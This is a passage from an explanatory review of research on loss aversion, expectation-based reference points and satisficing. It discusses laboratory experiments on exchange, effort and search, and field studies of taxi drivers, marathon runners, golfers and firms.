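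In most of this research, people read the possible outcomes and their probabilities before choosing, whereas players of a repeated game often have to learn from the payoffs they receive. Busch and Pachur (2024), in *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion?*, re-analysed experiments that compared these two ways of learning about a gamble. They found no credible difference in loss aversion, but few of the experiments used gambles with both gains and losses.

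### Swapping objects

In a second group of experiments, researchers try to identify the reference point itself. In a typical exchange experiment, the researcher gives each person one of two objects at random and offers to swap it for the other. About half of the people should therefore receive the object they like less and want to swap, but usually fewer do. This reluctance is part of the *endowment effect*, the tendency to value an object more highly once one has it.

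Loss aversion is one explanation for the endowment effect. If the object in hand is the reference point, giving it up feels like a loss. But Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, points out that inertia could also make people keep what they have. Zeif and Yechiam asked 400 people for their buying and selling prices for the same lottery ticket. The average selling price was 73% higher than the buying price, although the same people had an average λ of only 0.91 for $6 bets. An endowment effect by itself is therefore weak evidence of loss aversion.

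The basic experiment also can't show whether people's reference point is what they have or what they expect to have, because people who are given the object also expect to keep it. Ericson and Fuster (2011) separated the two by changing only the expectation. They told some people that they had an 80% chance of getting a mug for free at the end of the experiment, and others that they had a 10% chance. They then asked each person for the lowest amount of money they would accept in place of the mug. Nobody owned the mug yet, so a reference point based on current possessions would be the same in both groups. People with the 80% chance asked for more money, as Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts for someone who is loss-averse.

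### Working for an uncertain payment

In *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011) tested the same idea with paid work. Students in Bonn counted the zeros in tables of 150 ones and zeros, for 20 cents a table. They worked alone and could stop whenever they liked, up to an hour. Before starting, each student picked one of two sealed envelopes. One contained a card entitling them to their earnings, and the other a card for a fixed payment. They opened the envelope only after they had finished working.

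The fixed payment was 3 euros for 60 of the students and 7 euros for another 60. In both groups, each table adds 20 cents with a probability of one half, so it is worth 10 cents on average. A student who only weighs money against effort should therefore stop once 10 cents no longer makes up for the effort of counting another table, regardless of the fixed payment. The fixed payment also should not matter if the students' reference point is what they already had.

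If students measure gains and losses against what they expect, the value of completing another table depends on how much they have earned so far. While their earnings are below the fixed payment, another table also reduces their disappointment if they get the earnings instead. Once their earnings are above it, another table increases their disappointment if they get only the fixed payment. With η = 1 and λ = 2, as in the earlier examples, another table is worth 15 cents to them when their earnings are below the fixed payment and 5 cents when they are above it.

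A student who would count another table for 10 cents but not for 5 should therefore stop when their earnings equal the fixed payment. That takes 15 tables when the payment is 3 euros and 35 when it is 7.

Students worked significantly more when the fixed payment was 7 euros than when it was 3 euros. Many in each group stopped at exactly the amount of their fixed payment, and neither group clustered at the other's amount. Abeler and colleagues ran further groups to test whether students stopped there because the number was prominent, or worked more to repay the experimenter's generosity, and neither explained the results. Students who were more loss-averse in a separate set of lottery choices tended to stop closer to the fixed payment.

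A student who stops at exactly 7 euros looks like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 7 euros. Raising the pay per table to 80 cents could distinguish a loss-averse student from a satisficer. A table above the fixed payment would then be worth 20 cents to the student with λ = 2, who would keep working past 7 euros if another table took less than 20 cents' worth of effort. A satisficer would still stop at 7 euros. The link with loss aversion favours that explanation over satisficing, but Abeler and colleagues did not vary the pay in this way.

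### Mixed results

In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated both experiments, along with 16 others. Each replication had enough participants for at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. They found a significant effect in the original direction in 11 of the 18 replications, and across all 18 the effects averaged about two-thirds of their original size. Early estimates of how strongly expectations influence choice may therefore be too high.

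Other experiments testing whether expectations set the reference point have produced weaker or contradictory results. Among them, Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite Heffetz and List (2014) on the exchange of goods and Gneezy and colleagues (2017) on paid effort. These results could mean that expectations are a poor account of the reference point, but Campos-Mercade and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the tests, which had all assumed that everyone is loss-averse.

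Lottery experiments had already cast doubt on that assumption. In a review that Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite, Chapman and colleagues (2024) found that on average about 22% of people in laboratory studies weighed gains more heavily than losses, and up to 59% did in samples of the general population. Campos-Mercade and colleagues call such people *gain-seeking*. A change in expectations should move them in the opposite direction from loss-averse people, as the last section explained.

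### Measuring people before testing the theory

Campos-Mercade and colleagues ran two experiments, each with two stages. In the first stage, they measured how each person weighed gains against losses. In the second, they changed what people expected and tested whether the first measurement predicted how people responded.

In the first experiment, 500 people at the University of California, San Diego, chose how many rows of blurred Greek text they would transcribe at each of 30 rates of pay. Some rates were fixed, such as 20 cents a row, and others were uncertain, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a person with λ = 2 will do as much work for this uncertain rate as for a fixed rate of 15 cents, because they anticipate the disappointment of getting only 10. A person with λ = 0.5 will do as much as they would for a fixed 22.5 cents. Comparing someone's choices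 at fixed and uncertain rates therefore gives an estimate of their λ.

Campos-Mercade and colleagues had usable answers from 453 people. The average λ was 1.65, with 71% of people classified as loss-averse and 29% as gain-seeking. Half of the individual estimates were not significantly different from neutral, so these labels are uncertain for many people.

The second stage was the test described earlier, in which people had a 50% chance of being paid 20 cents a row and otherwise got a fixed amount, either $20 or nothing. The overall chance of getting the fixed $20 was 45% in one condition and 5% in the other. The table shows the value of one more row in the model for someone whose earnings are between zero and $20.

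| | $20 unlikely | $20 likely | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 6 cents | 14 cents | +8 cents |
| λ = 1 | 10 cents | 10 cents | none |
| λ = 0.5 | 12 cents | 8 cents | −4 cents |

If three-quarters of people had λ = 2 and the rest had λ = 0.5, the average change would be 5 cents. An experimenter who assumed that everyone had λ = 2 would expect 8 cents and might conclude that expectations mattered less than the theory predicts.

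On average, people chose to do about 26% more work when $20 was likely. As predicted, the increase tended to be larger for people with a higher λ, although the correlation was only 0.18. Gain-seeking people chose slightly more work on average, whereas the model predicts they would choose less, and loss-averse people responded less than it predicts. Errors in measuring λ could explain some of this, since misclassified people would blur the difference between the groups. Reference points that adjust slowly could also weaken the response.

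### How opposite responses can cancel out

In the second experiment, which used exchange, Campos-Mercade and colleagues gave each of 1,024 people in Bonn one of two objects, such as a USB stick or a set of erasable pens. They then asked how much people liked and wanted each object and which they would prefer to keep. People who rated their own object unusually highly got a higher estimate of λ. By this measure, 76% were loss-averse and 24% gain-seeking, though the exact spread of λ depended heavily on the statistical assumptions.

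Someone might rate a USB stick highly because they need one. The second stage used a different pair of objects, a picnic mat and a thermos, because a taste for USB sticks should not predict what a person does with a thermos. Some participants received the two pairs in the reverse order.

In this stage, people again received one object and chose whether to keep or swap it. One group got whatever they chose. In the other group, anyone who chose to keep their object still had a 50% chance of having to swap it.

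Suppose both objects are worth 10 euros to someone with λ = 2. If they choose to swap, they know what they will get, and the choice has a utility of 10. If they try to keep their object, they could end up with either. Half the time, the result differs from the one they compare it with, so they feel the loss of one object (−20) and the gain of the other (+10). This lowers the utility of trying to keep the object to 10 − 5 = 5, so they choose to swap. For someone with λ = 0.5, the same comparison is pleasant on balance (−5 and +10), which raises the utility to 12.5, and they try to keep it. (This calculation uses the version of Kőszegi and Rabin's model in which expectations adjust to the choice before the outcome is known.)

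About 38% of people in each group chose to swap, so the threat of a forced swap had no effect on average. An experimenter who looked only at this average would probably reject the theory. The next table shows how two real effects could cancel out to produce the same result. The division between the two types is invented for illustration.

| Number who choose to swap | No forced swaps | 50% chance of a forced swap |
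|---|---|---|
| 75 loss-averse people | 24 | 30 |
| 25 gain-seeking people | 14 | 8 |
| All 100 people | 38 | 38 |

Because of the threat, six more loss-averse people swap and six fewer gain-seeking people do. The smaller gain-seeking group can cancel out the larger one because 24% of its members change their choice, compared with 8% of the loss-averse group. Campos-Mercade and colleagues show that the model can produce a stronger response from gain-seeking people in the exchange setting.

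Their data fit this explanation fairly well. An increase of 1 in λ went with a rise of about 22 percentage points in the threat's effect. People became less willing to swap at every level of λ below 1, as predicted, and people with a high λ generally became more willing. A reference point that depended only on what people already had would not produce this pattern, because that reference point would be the same with or without the threat.

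But the effect changed direction at a λ of about 1.5 instead of 1, so people classified as mildly loss-averse responded like gain-seekers. More loss-averse people were also less likely to swap when there was no threat. In the version of the model used for the predictions, λ should make no difference there, although another version allows for one. Expectations still help to explain how people respond to the threat, but λ, the threat and their interaction together explained only about 2% of the variation in who chose to swap.

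### From laboratory expectations to everyday thresholds

In these experiments, the researchers create an expectation, state the probabilities and keep the alternatives the same, so when behaviour differs between groups, the expectation is very likely the reason. It is harder to tell how much expectations matter compared with other possible reference points. Campos-Mercade and colleagues simulated people whose reference point was partly an expectation and partly fixed in advance. The simulated choices showed the same general pattern as the real ones, even when the fixed part was large.

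Outside the laboratory, nobody tells people which amount to compare an outcome with. A worker who gets a 2% raise might compare it with last year's pay, a colleague's raise or the 5% they had hoped for. Laboratory experiments can show that each of these would matter if it were the reference point, but not which one the worker uses.

Applying a λ measured in one kind of decision to another kind is also risky. Campos-Mercade and colleagues estimated λ from both lottery choices and work choices in the San Diego experiment. The two estimates had a correlation of only 0.09, and the lottery estimate did not predict how people's effort responded to expectations. Abeler and colleagues did find a link between lottery choices and effort, so the evidence is mixed.

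## Laboratory experiments on satisficing

### Why the final choice is not enough

A person who picks an option worth $12 from a set that also contains one worth $15 may be a satisficer who found the $12 option first and judged it good enough. They may also be an optimiser who decided that further search was not worth the effort, or someone who examined every option but misjudged the values. *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) points out that final choices can test satisficing only if people always look at the options in the same order.

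Experimenters therefore need a record of the search. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) lists two predictions that such a record can test. The first is that a satisficer should choose the last option they looked at, unless they looked at every option. The second is that the value of the best option seen so far should predict whether they keep searching.

An optimiser with a constant search cost also stops at a fixed threshold, so it can pass both tests. The experimenter also has to change the conditions to find out where a threshold comes from.

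### Choosing among sums

Caplin, Dean and Martin asked students at New York University to choose among dollar amounts written in words as sums. For example, "seven minus two plus four minus one" was worth $8. Each sum had either three or seven additions and subtractions, and each set had 10, 20 or 40 options. The average option was worth about $4 and a few were worth much more. The students had seen a graph of how common each value was.

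In the ordinary version of the task, 22 students could take as long as they liked, and only their final choice counted. They missed the best option in 38% of rounds and earned 17% less than they could have. When the options were 40 complicated sums, they missed the best one in 65% of rounds.

A second version, with 76 other students, recorded the search. Students had up to two minutes and could change their selection at any time. They were paid for the option they had selected at a random moment, and learned which moment only after the round. They therefore had an incentive to select each better option as soon as they found it.

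If students work out one sum at a time and remember the best, each new selection should be worth more than the last. Almost 70% of the students followed this pattern in over 90% of their selections. Caplin and colleagues compared each student with simulated students who selected at random, and kept the 68 who did clearly better than chance.

They then looked for a reservation level, the value at which a student stops searching. They assumed that everyone in a given condition had the same average level v̄, which varied a little from one decision to the next. The probability of stopping with an option worth v is then

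P(stop) = Φ(v − v̄),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With v̄ = $10, a student stops half the time at $10, 84% of the time at $11 and 16% of the time at $9. The table shows the levels that fitted best, and the share of decisions to stop or continue that were on the correct side of the level. Stopping at random would give 50%.

| Number of options | Simple sums: level | Decisions explained | Complicated sums: level | Decisions explained |
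|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | 90% | $6.36 | 81% |
| 20 | $11.18 | 87% | $9.95 | 78% |
| 40 | $15.54 | 82% | $10.84 | 78% |

Two other explanations fit the data less well. If students had searched for a set time, those who found a good option early would have carried on as long as the rest, but they stopped sooner. If students had examined every option and made arithmetical mistakes, the standard deviation of those mistakes for 40 simple sums would have had to be about $3.50, nearly as much as the average option was worth. Even then, they would have missed the best option only 25% of the time, but they actually missed it 38% of the time.

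The record contains only the options that students selected, so a student who selected $12, worked out five worse sums and then gave up looks the same as one who stopped at $12 immediately. Differences between students may also account for some of the unexplained decisions, since the estimates use one level for everyone in a condition.

### A threshold, but not the optimal one

The reservation level was lower for complicated sums, as it should be if they take more effort to work out. But it also rose with the number of options. An optimiser's reservation level would not rise, because the expected gain from checking one more option is the same whether 5 or 35 remain.

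This discrepancy is easiest to see in the ordinary version of the task, where the level for simple sums was $10.05 with 10 options and $16.38 with 40. For an optimiser who cares only about average earnings, stopping at $10.05 makes sense if each look costs about 32 cents, and stopping at $16.38 only if it costs less than 7 cents, even though the sums were equally hard in both sets.

Students also did not respond to the random payment time as an optimiser would. As a round goes on, the computer is more likely to have fixed the payment already, so further search is worth less and the best threshold falls. An optimiser might therefore keep searching with $10 in hand early in a round and stop with $9 later on, but would not do the reverse. Someone with a fixed threshold would do neither. Caplin and colleagues found that students broke the fixed-threshold rule in 24% of the comparisons to which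 it applied, and the falling-threshold rule in 32% of the comparisons to which that rule applied, so allowing the threshold to fall did not describe the students better.

Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students were following a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking at more of a large selection is also a way to learn what is available, though in this experiment they already knew that. This explanation fits Simon's view of satisficing better than the view that people calculate a stopping point from the cost of search. However, the level ranged from about $6 to $16 depending on the set, so it isn't a personal constant.

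### Watching where people look

Eye tracking can show which options a person looked at and passed over. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) gave 41 hungry students three seconds to choose a snack from a set of 4, 9 or 16. The students had already rated each snack from −5 to 5. At the end, they could eat the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected round.

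The chance of stopping at a snack rose gradually with its rating and never exceeded 50%. If participants had used a fixed threshold, the chance would have been close to zero for ratings below the threshold and 100% above it. The analysis used only the first two seconds of each round, so running out of time does not explain the difference.

A gradual rise would be consistent with satisficing, because it could come from averaging over people with different thresholds or from the random variation that Caplin and colleagues allowed for. The 50% ceiling is harder to explain, because any satisficer should find a snack they like very much good enough.

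The students, too, searched less than they could. They looked at 3.3 of the four snacks on average, although looking at all four takes only about a second and a half. The best-fitting rule was a mixture in which the chance of stopping rises with both the value of the best snack seen so far and the time spent. After stopping, the students usually chose the best snack they had seen. Lu and Hutchinson (2017) also found that a fixed threshold fitted the eye movements of online shoppers less well than a model in which the value of further search changes over time.

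Effort may explain much of the difference from the experiment with sums. Working out another sum takes effort, but looking at another snack takes about a third of a second, so there is little reason to stop at a good snack while time remains.

In both experiments, the order of search affected what students chose. When shown nine snacks, students chose the one in the centre almost 60% more often than similar snacks elsewhere, because they usually looked there first. In the recorded version of the sums task, about half of the students worked down the screen from the top, and these students did worse when the best option was near the bottom.

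A simpler test is whether people look at an alternative when the first option is good enough. *Information acquisition in Adapt/Exchange decisions* (2024) gave 25 people a choice between adapting a current solution and exchanging it for a different one. The full sample did not support the prediction that people would check the exchange option only if the adapt option was inadequate. Some people checked the exchange option before they could know whether adapting was good enough. Without the four who did this most often, the evidence against the prediction was no longer significant (p = 0.107). A non-significant result from 21 people is weak support for satisficing, especially because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data.

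### Offers that expire

Simon's house seller cannot go back to an offer after turning it down. Baumann, Singmann and colleagues studied this kind of search with plane tickets in *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior* (2020). Their 129 participants each played 200 rounds. In each round, they saw up to ten ticket prices, one at a time, and had to accept or reject each before seeing the next. Anyone who reached the tenth ticket had to take it. Prices averaged $180 with a standard deviation of $20, and participants had practised with these prices beforehand.

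The threshold here is the highest price a person will accept, so people become less selective as their threshold rises. The optimal threshold at the ninth ticket is $180, the average price of the one ticket left. Working backwards from there gives about $172 at the eighth ticket, $162 at the fifth and $156 at the first. The optimal threshold therefore rises slowly at first and steeply at the end.

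Baumann and colleagues found that people's limits rose in almost a straight line. A model with a straight-line limit and one that allowed any limit at each position fitted almost equally well. A model in which people followed a biased version of the optimal curve failed for 35% of participants, compared with about 8% for the other two. Because of the straight line, people accepted too readily at the start and were too demanding near the end. They took the ninth ticket only 28% of the time, when 50% would have been best. Even so, they earned only 6% less than an optimiser.

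People searched too long when the experimenters made cheap tickets rare, and stopped too soon when cheap tickets were plentiful. The starting limit and the slope changed with the range of prices, but the line stayed straight. Baumann and colleagues found the same pattern with realistic prices for household products.

People who depart from the optimum may still be optimising, but with the wrong beliefs. In *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making*, people saw up to five numbers between 0 and 150 and could keep one. Their thresholds for accepting a number were higher than optimal, but nobody had told them the range, so they may have expected larger numbers than appeared. *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions* links such mistaken expectations to choices among real phone-contract prices.

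Where someone stops is even less informative. *Digital Nudge Effects in Optimal Stopping Games* (2026) describes a game with ten boxes in which 41% of participants stopped at one of the first three and 50% stopped at the sixth, ninth or tenth. Only 3.3% stopped in the range the paper calls optimal. The early group may have had low thresholds, but some of them may just have opened a good box.

### Why the threshold falls

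Simon's aspiration level falls because the search is going badly, whereas the limit in Baumann and colleagues' model depends only on how many tickets are left. Two people at the sixth ticket have the same limit, even if one has seen only expensive tickets and the other has narrowly turned down several cheap ones.

*The Consumer’s Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level*, published in 2026, reviews an older model that is closer to Simon's idea. After each price, the new limit is

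b × (old limit) + (1 − b) × (latest price),

where b is a number between 0 and 1. With b = 0.9 and a limit of $160, seeing a price of $190 raises the limit to $163, while seeing $170 raises it to only $161. The experimental evidence for this model was inconclusive.

Baumann and colleagues' results suggest that the number of remaining offers matters more than the prices already seen. Performance also did not change noticeably over the 200 rounds. But their participants had learned the range of prices in advance, so a run of expensive tickets gave them little new information. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether aspiration levels adapt to experience.

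People can also lower their thresholds when doing so doesn't raise their expected payoff. In *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011) had people search for wages under constant conditions, so the reservation wage with the highest expected payoff was also constant. People's reservation wages nevertheless fell sharply. The data suggested that searching became more unpleasant over time, rather than that people were responding to the search costs they had built up. If so, the searchers may have been weighing costs sensibly, including impatience or boredom that the experimenter's formula left out.

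Fu, Sefton and Upward (2017), in *Social comparisons in job search*, found a similar decline, which was about as fast when people searched alone as when they could see how a partner was doing. Within a search, however, a partner's wage acted as a reference point, so reference points can influence acceptance thresholds in the laboratory too.

A fixed aspiration level thus describes people fairly well when they can return to earlier options and know roughly what to expect, but poorly when offers expire or waiting becomes tiresome. The optimal rule correctly predicts the direction of some changes, such as lower standards when search is harder or time is short, but not the effect of set size or how quickly standards fall.

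### The maximising scale

Psychologists have also studied satisficing by asking people about their habits. In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) developed a scale of 13 statements, such as "I never settle for second best". People rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Schwartz and colleagues called people with high scores maximisers and people with low scores satisficers.

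In seven samples totalling 1,747 people, maximisers reported more regret (a correlation of 0.52). In the samples where Schwartz and colleagues also measured depression and happiness, maximisers were more depressed (0.34) and less happy (−0.25), though maximising accounted for only about 6% of the differences in happiness between people. Scores were fairly stable. When 102 students took the test four times over nine months, their later scores correlated with their first at 0.73 to 0.82.

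Schwartz and colleagues attribute maximisers' lower happiness to regret, since someone who wants the best can rarely be sure of having found it. Consistent with this, the link between maximising and happiness shrank from −0.25 to −0.08 when they controlled for regret. But they did not change how much anyone maximised, so unhappiness might instead make people doubt their choices.

The scale may also measure more than maximising. *Are maximizers really unhappy?* argues that many of its statements have little to do with seeking the best option. The scale's statements fall into three groups: looking around for alternatives, finding choices difficult, and having high standards. Someone who struggles to choose a present for a friend gets a higher score, even if they buy the first decent thing they see. If unhappy people find decisions harder, the statements about difficulty would make scores correlate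 with unhappiness even if wanting the best did no harm.

Schwartz and colleagues' own figures give this criticism some support. The two statements most plainly about high standards had the weakest correlations with the rest of the scale, 0.20 and 0.25. In one sample, people with high maximising scores were significantly less happy, but people who demanded perfection of themselves were not. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (2016), which Schwartz co-wrote, defines maximising more narrowly as the goal of making the best choice.

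The questionnaire research and the search experiments also lead to different conclusions about what happens when people have more options. Schwartz and colleagues argued that a satisficer who has found something good enough can ignore any further options. But in the experiment with sums, the level that counted as good enough rose by more than half when the number of simple sums went from 10 to 40. Satisficing at a given level may protect people from an excess of choice, but the level does not seem to stay fixed as options are added.

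Stable scores are easier to reconcile with changing thresholds, because everyone's threshold could rise in a larger set while the same people remained the most demanding. A researcher could check this by giving the scale to people whose search they also record and seeing whether those with high scores have higher reservation levels. The scale alone can't show this, because none of its statements is about what a person would accept.

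One statement is directly relevant to the game models' rule that a player keeps an action as long as its payoff is satisfactory. It describes someone who checks other radio stations for something better even when fairly satisfied with the current one. A person who behaved this way in a repeated game would sometimes abandon a satisfactory action, whatever their aspiration level.

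## Field evidence from workers, athletes and firms

### Taxi drivers and the daily income target

A New York taxi driver who leases a cab for a 12-hour shift pays a fixed fee, keeps all the fares and can go home at any time. This makes taxi drivers useful for studying how people decide when to stop working. A driver who wants to earn the most for the fewest hours should work longer on days when fares are good and go home early on slow days. A driver who aims to earn $240 a day does the opposite, stopping after 8 hours at $30 an hour and after 10 hours at $24.

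The *elasticity* of hours is the percentage change in hours that goes with a 1% rise in hourly earnings. It is positive for the first driver and −1 for the second. Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cab Drivers*, estimated it from three samples totaling 1,826 shifts. Simple comparisons of hours and hourly earnings gave elasticities between −0.19 and −0.62, as Farber (2014) recounts in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*. Camerer and colleagues inferred that drivers work until they reach a daily income target.

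This calculation can produce a negative elasticity even if drivers have no target. Taxi drivers have no recorded hourly wage, so the researcher divides the day's income by the hours worked. Suppose a driver earns $240 in 8 hours every day, but the handwritten trip sheets show 7.5 hours on one day and 8.5 on another. Hourly earnings then appear to be $32 on the first day and about $28 on the second. The driver seems to have worked less because pay was better, and the elasticity comes out at −1, as it would for a driver with an income target. Economists call this error *division bias*.

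To correct for this problem, Camerer and colleagues replaced each driver's hourly earnings with a prediction based on what other drivers earned on the same date, since a mistake in one driver's hours does not affect the others' earnings. The elasticity became more negative in the two larger samples, between −0.93 and −1.31, and was close to zero in the smallest. So division bias in individual trip sheets is not the whole explanation. But the larger samples covered only eight days in 1990 and three days in 1988. The correction therefore compared only a few dates, and anything else that differed between them could have affected how long drivers worked.

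### Stopping after each trip

Another way to test for an income target is to look at whether a driver stops work after each trip, which doesn't require an hourly wage. If drivers have an income target, they should be more likely to stop as their income for the day grows. If they stop because they are tired, hours worked should matter instead. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2003), Farber analyzed 584 trip sheets from 21 drivers and found that hours were the main influence and that income had a weak effect at best. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), Farber allowed for an income target that could vary from day to day. Drivers may have had such a target, but it varied a great deal, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it.

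Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, used the same trip sheets but assumed that each driver had a target for hours as well as income. Following Kőszegi and Rabin, they set these targets to the driver's expected hours and income, estimated from earlier shifts on the same day of the week.

Suppose a driver expects to earn $200 in 8 hours and treats both figures as targets. On a good day, at $32 an hour, the driver reaches the income target after about 6 hours and the hours target after 8. On a bad day, at $20 an hour, the driver reaches the hours target first and needs 10 hours to earn $200. A driver who always stops at the second target would therefore stop at the hours target on good days and the income target on bad days, working 8 and 10 hours respectively.

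Crawford and Meng divided the shifts according to whether the first hour had gone better or worse than expected. After a good first hour, each further hour of work raised the chance of stopping after a trip by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 after a bad one. That difference fits the two-target model and is hard to explain if drivers have no targets. The evidence on income is weaker. Income's effect was statistically significant only after a bad first hour, as the model predicts, but the two estimates were almost the same size. An extra $100 raised the chance of stopping by 3.7 points after a bad first hour and 3.5 after a good one.

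The model would also have fitted the reverse pattern, in which drivers stop at the first target they reach. Crawford and Meng found this pattern in an earlier version of their analysis, but concluded that the result was biased because they had divided the shifts by total earnings, which depend on when the driver stops.

### Five years of electronic records

New York later required every taxi to record its trips electronically, which gave Farber data on about 180 million trips a year from 2009 to 2013. His main analysis used a random sample of 8,802 drivers. The table compares its estimates with those from 1997.

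| | Shifts | Elasticity from the driver's own hourly earnings | Elasticity from other drivers' earnings that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and colleagues | 1,826 | −0.62 to −0.19 | −1.31 to −0.93 (two larger samples) |
| Farber | 5,047,343 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

Farber still found a slightly negative elasticity of hours worked when he used each driver's own hourly earnings, but a clearly positive one when he used other drivers' earnings. By the second estimate, drivers worked about 6% longer when hourly earnings were 10% higher, or roughly half an hour more on a nine-hour shift.

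In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, only surprises make drivers behave as if they had a fixed target. About seven-eighths of the variation in average hourly earnings was predictable, mostly from the hour and the day of the week. Loss aversion could therefore affect only drivers' response to the remaining eighth.

Farber's main estimate already accounted for most of the predictable variation. If λ is 1.5, which is fairly low, drivers should stop exactly at their income target whenever the day's hourly earnings are between about 14% below and 13% above what they expected. Earnings fell within that range on about 98% of days, so the elasticity of hours worked with respect to unexpected changes in hourly earnings should have been close to −1. Even on the half of days when earnings were closest to expectations, Farber found an elasticity of +0.38.

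Some drivers might still have had income targets. Farber estimated an elasticity for each regular driver, and it was negative for about 25% of those on the day shift and 11% of those on the night shift, but below −0.5 for almost none. New drivers' elasticity rose from about 0.3 in their second week to 0.7 by their third year. Drivers with low elasticities were more likely to quit early, but elasticity also rose among the drivers who stayed, so they seem to have learned.

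Income targets had also become a popular explanation for why taxis are hard to find in the rain, on the theory that drivers reach their target quickly and go home. Farber found about 7% fewer taxis on the streets in rainy hours. But drivers earned no more per hour than usual, because slow traffic cancelled out the benefit of having more passengers, so rain could not have helped them reach a target sooner.

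### A target that moves during the shift

*Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Thakral and Tô, 2021) looks at when during a shift each taxi driver earned their money, since average earnings across the city reveal little about how a driver reacts to a lucky fare. After 8.5 hours of work, a driver whose earnings for the day are 10% higher is about 3% more likely to stop, a small effect that would raise a 10% chance of stopping to 10.3%. If all the extra money came in the last hour, the driver is about 10% more likely to stop. Extra money from the first four hours makes little or no difference.

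Thakral and Tô explain this with a reference point that adjusts to earnings after a delay. Suppose a driver expects to make $280 and gets an unexpected $28 early in the shift. By the evening the driver expects $308, and the extra money no longer feels like a gain. If the $28 comes in the last hour, the driver still compares earnings with $280 and feels ahead.

A reference point that adjusts during the day helps to reconcile the earlier results. When business is good from the start, the driver's reference point rises with earnings, and the good fares are a reason to keep working. Unexpectedly high earnings late in the day are a reason to stop. The estimates are evidence against an income target that stays fixed all day, but not against all reference points.

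Tiredness could produce some of the same pattern. Tired drivers go home after a poor hour, leaving mostly energetic ones at work, but some tired drivers stay after a good hour. The drivers still at work after a good hour are therefore more likely to stop soon, even if none of them has a target.

### Marathon times just under four hours

Runners' abilities vary smoothly, and nothing physical changes at the four-hour mark. If runners cared only about being as fast as they could, about as many should finish in 3:59 as in 4:01. An excess of results on one side of a point is called *bunching*. To measure it, researchers use the results further from the point to estimate how many they would expect near it, then compare this estimate with the actual number.

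Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2017) analysed 9,789,093 marathon finishing times in *Reference-Dependent Preferences* and found significant bunching just under round numbers such as four hours. The runners planned for these times and adjusted their effort near the finish.

A kink in the value function would produce bunching. Suppose cutting a minute is worth 2 units to a runner who is over four hours but only 1 unit to a runner who is under. Runners push harder until the effort of cutting another minute outweighs its value. A runner will therefore aim for exactly four hours if cutting a minute at that point takes between 1 and 2 units of effort. As a result, runners of somewhat different abilities finish in the same time.

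A jump in satisfaction would produce bunching too, but it should also leave a gap just above four hours, because a runner heading for 4:01 could get the whole jump with a little more effort. Runners can't control their times perfectly, which makes the gap harder to detect. When researchers have asked runners for their own goals, satisfaction fell more steeply for times slower than the goal and also jumped at the goal itself.

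Bunching can have other causes. Some races require a qualifying time, organisers may provide pacesetters who aim for round times, and runners may stay with a group. Allen and colleagues concluded that none of these explained the pattern. They also found that its general shape fitted the strength of loss aversion measured in laboratories. That agreement is reassuring, but it does not show why four hours matters to runners. A slower time may disappoint them, or they may want to tell friends they ran under four hours.

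Bunching also doesn't show whether a runner is satisficing. One person might speed up to avoid 4:01, and another who could have run 3:55 might ease off because 3:59 is good enough. Both finish just under 4:00. Split times recorded during the race can help distinguish them, because the first runner speeds up near the end and the second slows down.

### Putting for par and for birdie

In professional golf, the player with the fewest strokes over the tournament wins. Each hole has a *par*, the number of strokes a good player should need. One stroke under par is a birdie, and one over is a bogey. A successful putt saves a stroke whether it is for par or for birdie, so a player who cares only about the total should try equally hard on both. A player who treats par as the reference point should try harder on putts for par, because missing one would mean a loss.

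Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, compared more than 2.5 million putts whose positions the tour had measured by laser. Players hit birdie putts more cautiously than similar par putts and made them about 2 percentage points less often. This added about one stroke to a player's score in a 72-hole tournament and cost the top 20 golfers a combined $1.2 million in prize money.

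Pope and Schweitzer found that golfers made par putts more often than birdie putts, even after they compared putts from the same distance and allowed for earlier putts on the green. These adjustments matter because birdie putts are usually longer, and a player putting for par has often already missed a birdie putt and seen how the ball rolls on that green.

Golf gives clearer evidence of a reference point than of an aspiration level. A golfer putting for birdie cannot decide that par is good enough and stop, because the ball still has to go in the hole. A golfer satisfied with par might concentrate less on the birdie putt, but the success rates would look the same if missing a par putt hurt more than missing a birdie putt.

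### Firms that search when they fall short

A firm can see how well a practice worked and then keep or change it, which makes the firm more like a player in a repeated game. Richard Cyert and James March built on Simon's ideas in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. In their account, managers compare the firm's performance with an aspiration level. If it falls short, they look for a solution, starting close to the problem and to what the firm already does, and stop when they find one that restores performance to an acceptable level. They have little reason to search when performance is already satisfactory.

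According to INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020), the theory had little empirical support for 30 years. Henrich Greve then realised that he could test it with data on radio stations that had been collected for another purpose. The data included each station's audience share and any changes to its format, such as from rock music to news. In a 1998 study, Greve found that stations became less likely to change format as their performance improved, and that the likelihood fell faster above their aspiration level.

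The change in slope is important because even a firm without an aspiration level has more reason to drop a format that is doing badly. If the chance of a change fell steadily as audience share rose, that would not be evidence of a threshold. In *Low Performance, Firm Size, and Factory Expansion in the Shipbuilding Industry*, Audia and Greve (2006) point out that most earlier studies of risk-taking by firms had assumed the same slope above and below the aspiration level. Those studies could show that performance mattered, but not that its effect changed at the threshold.

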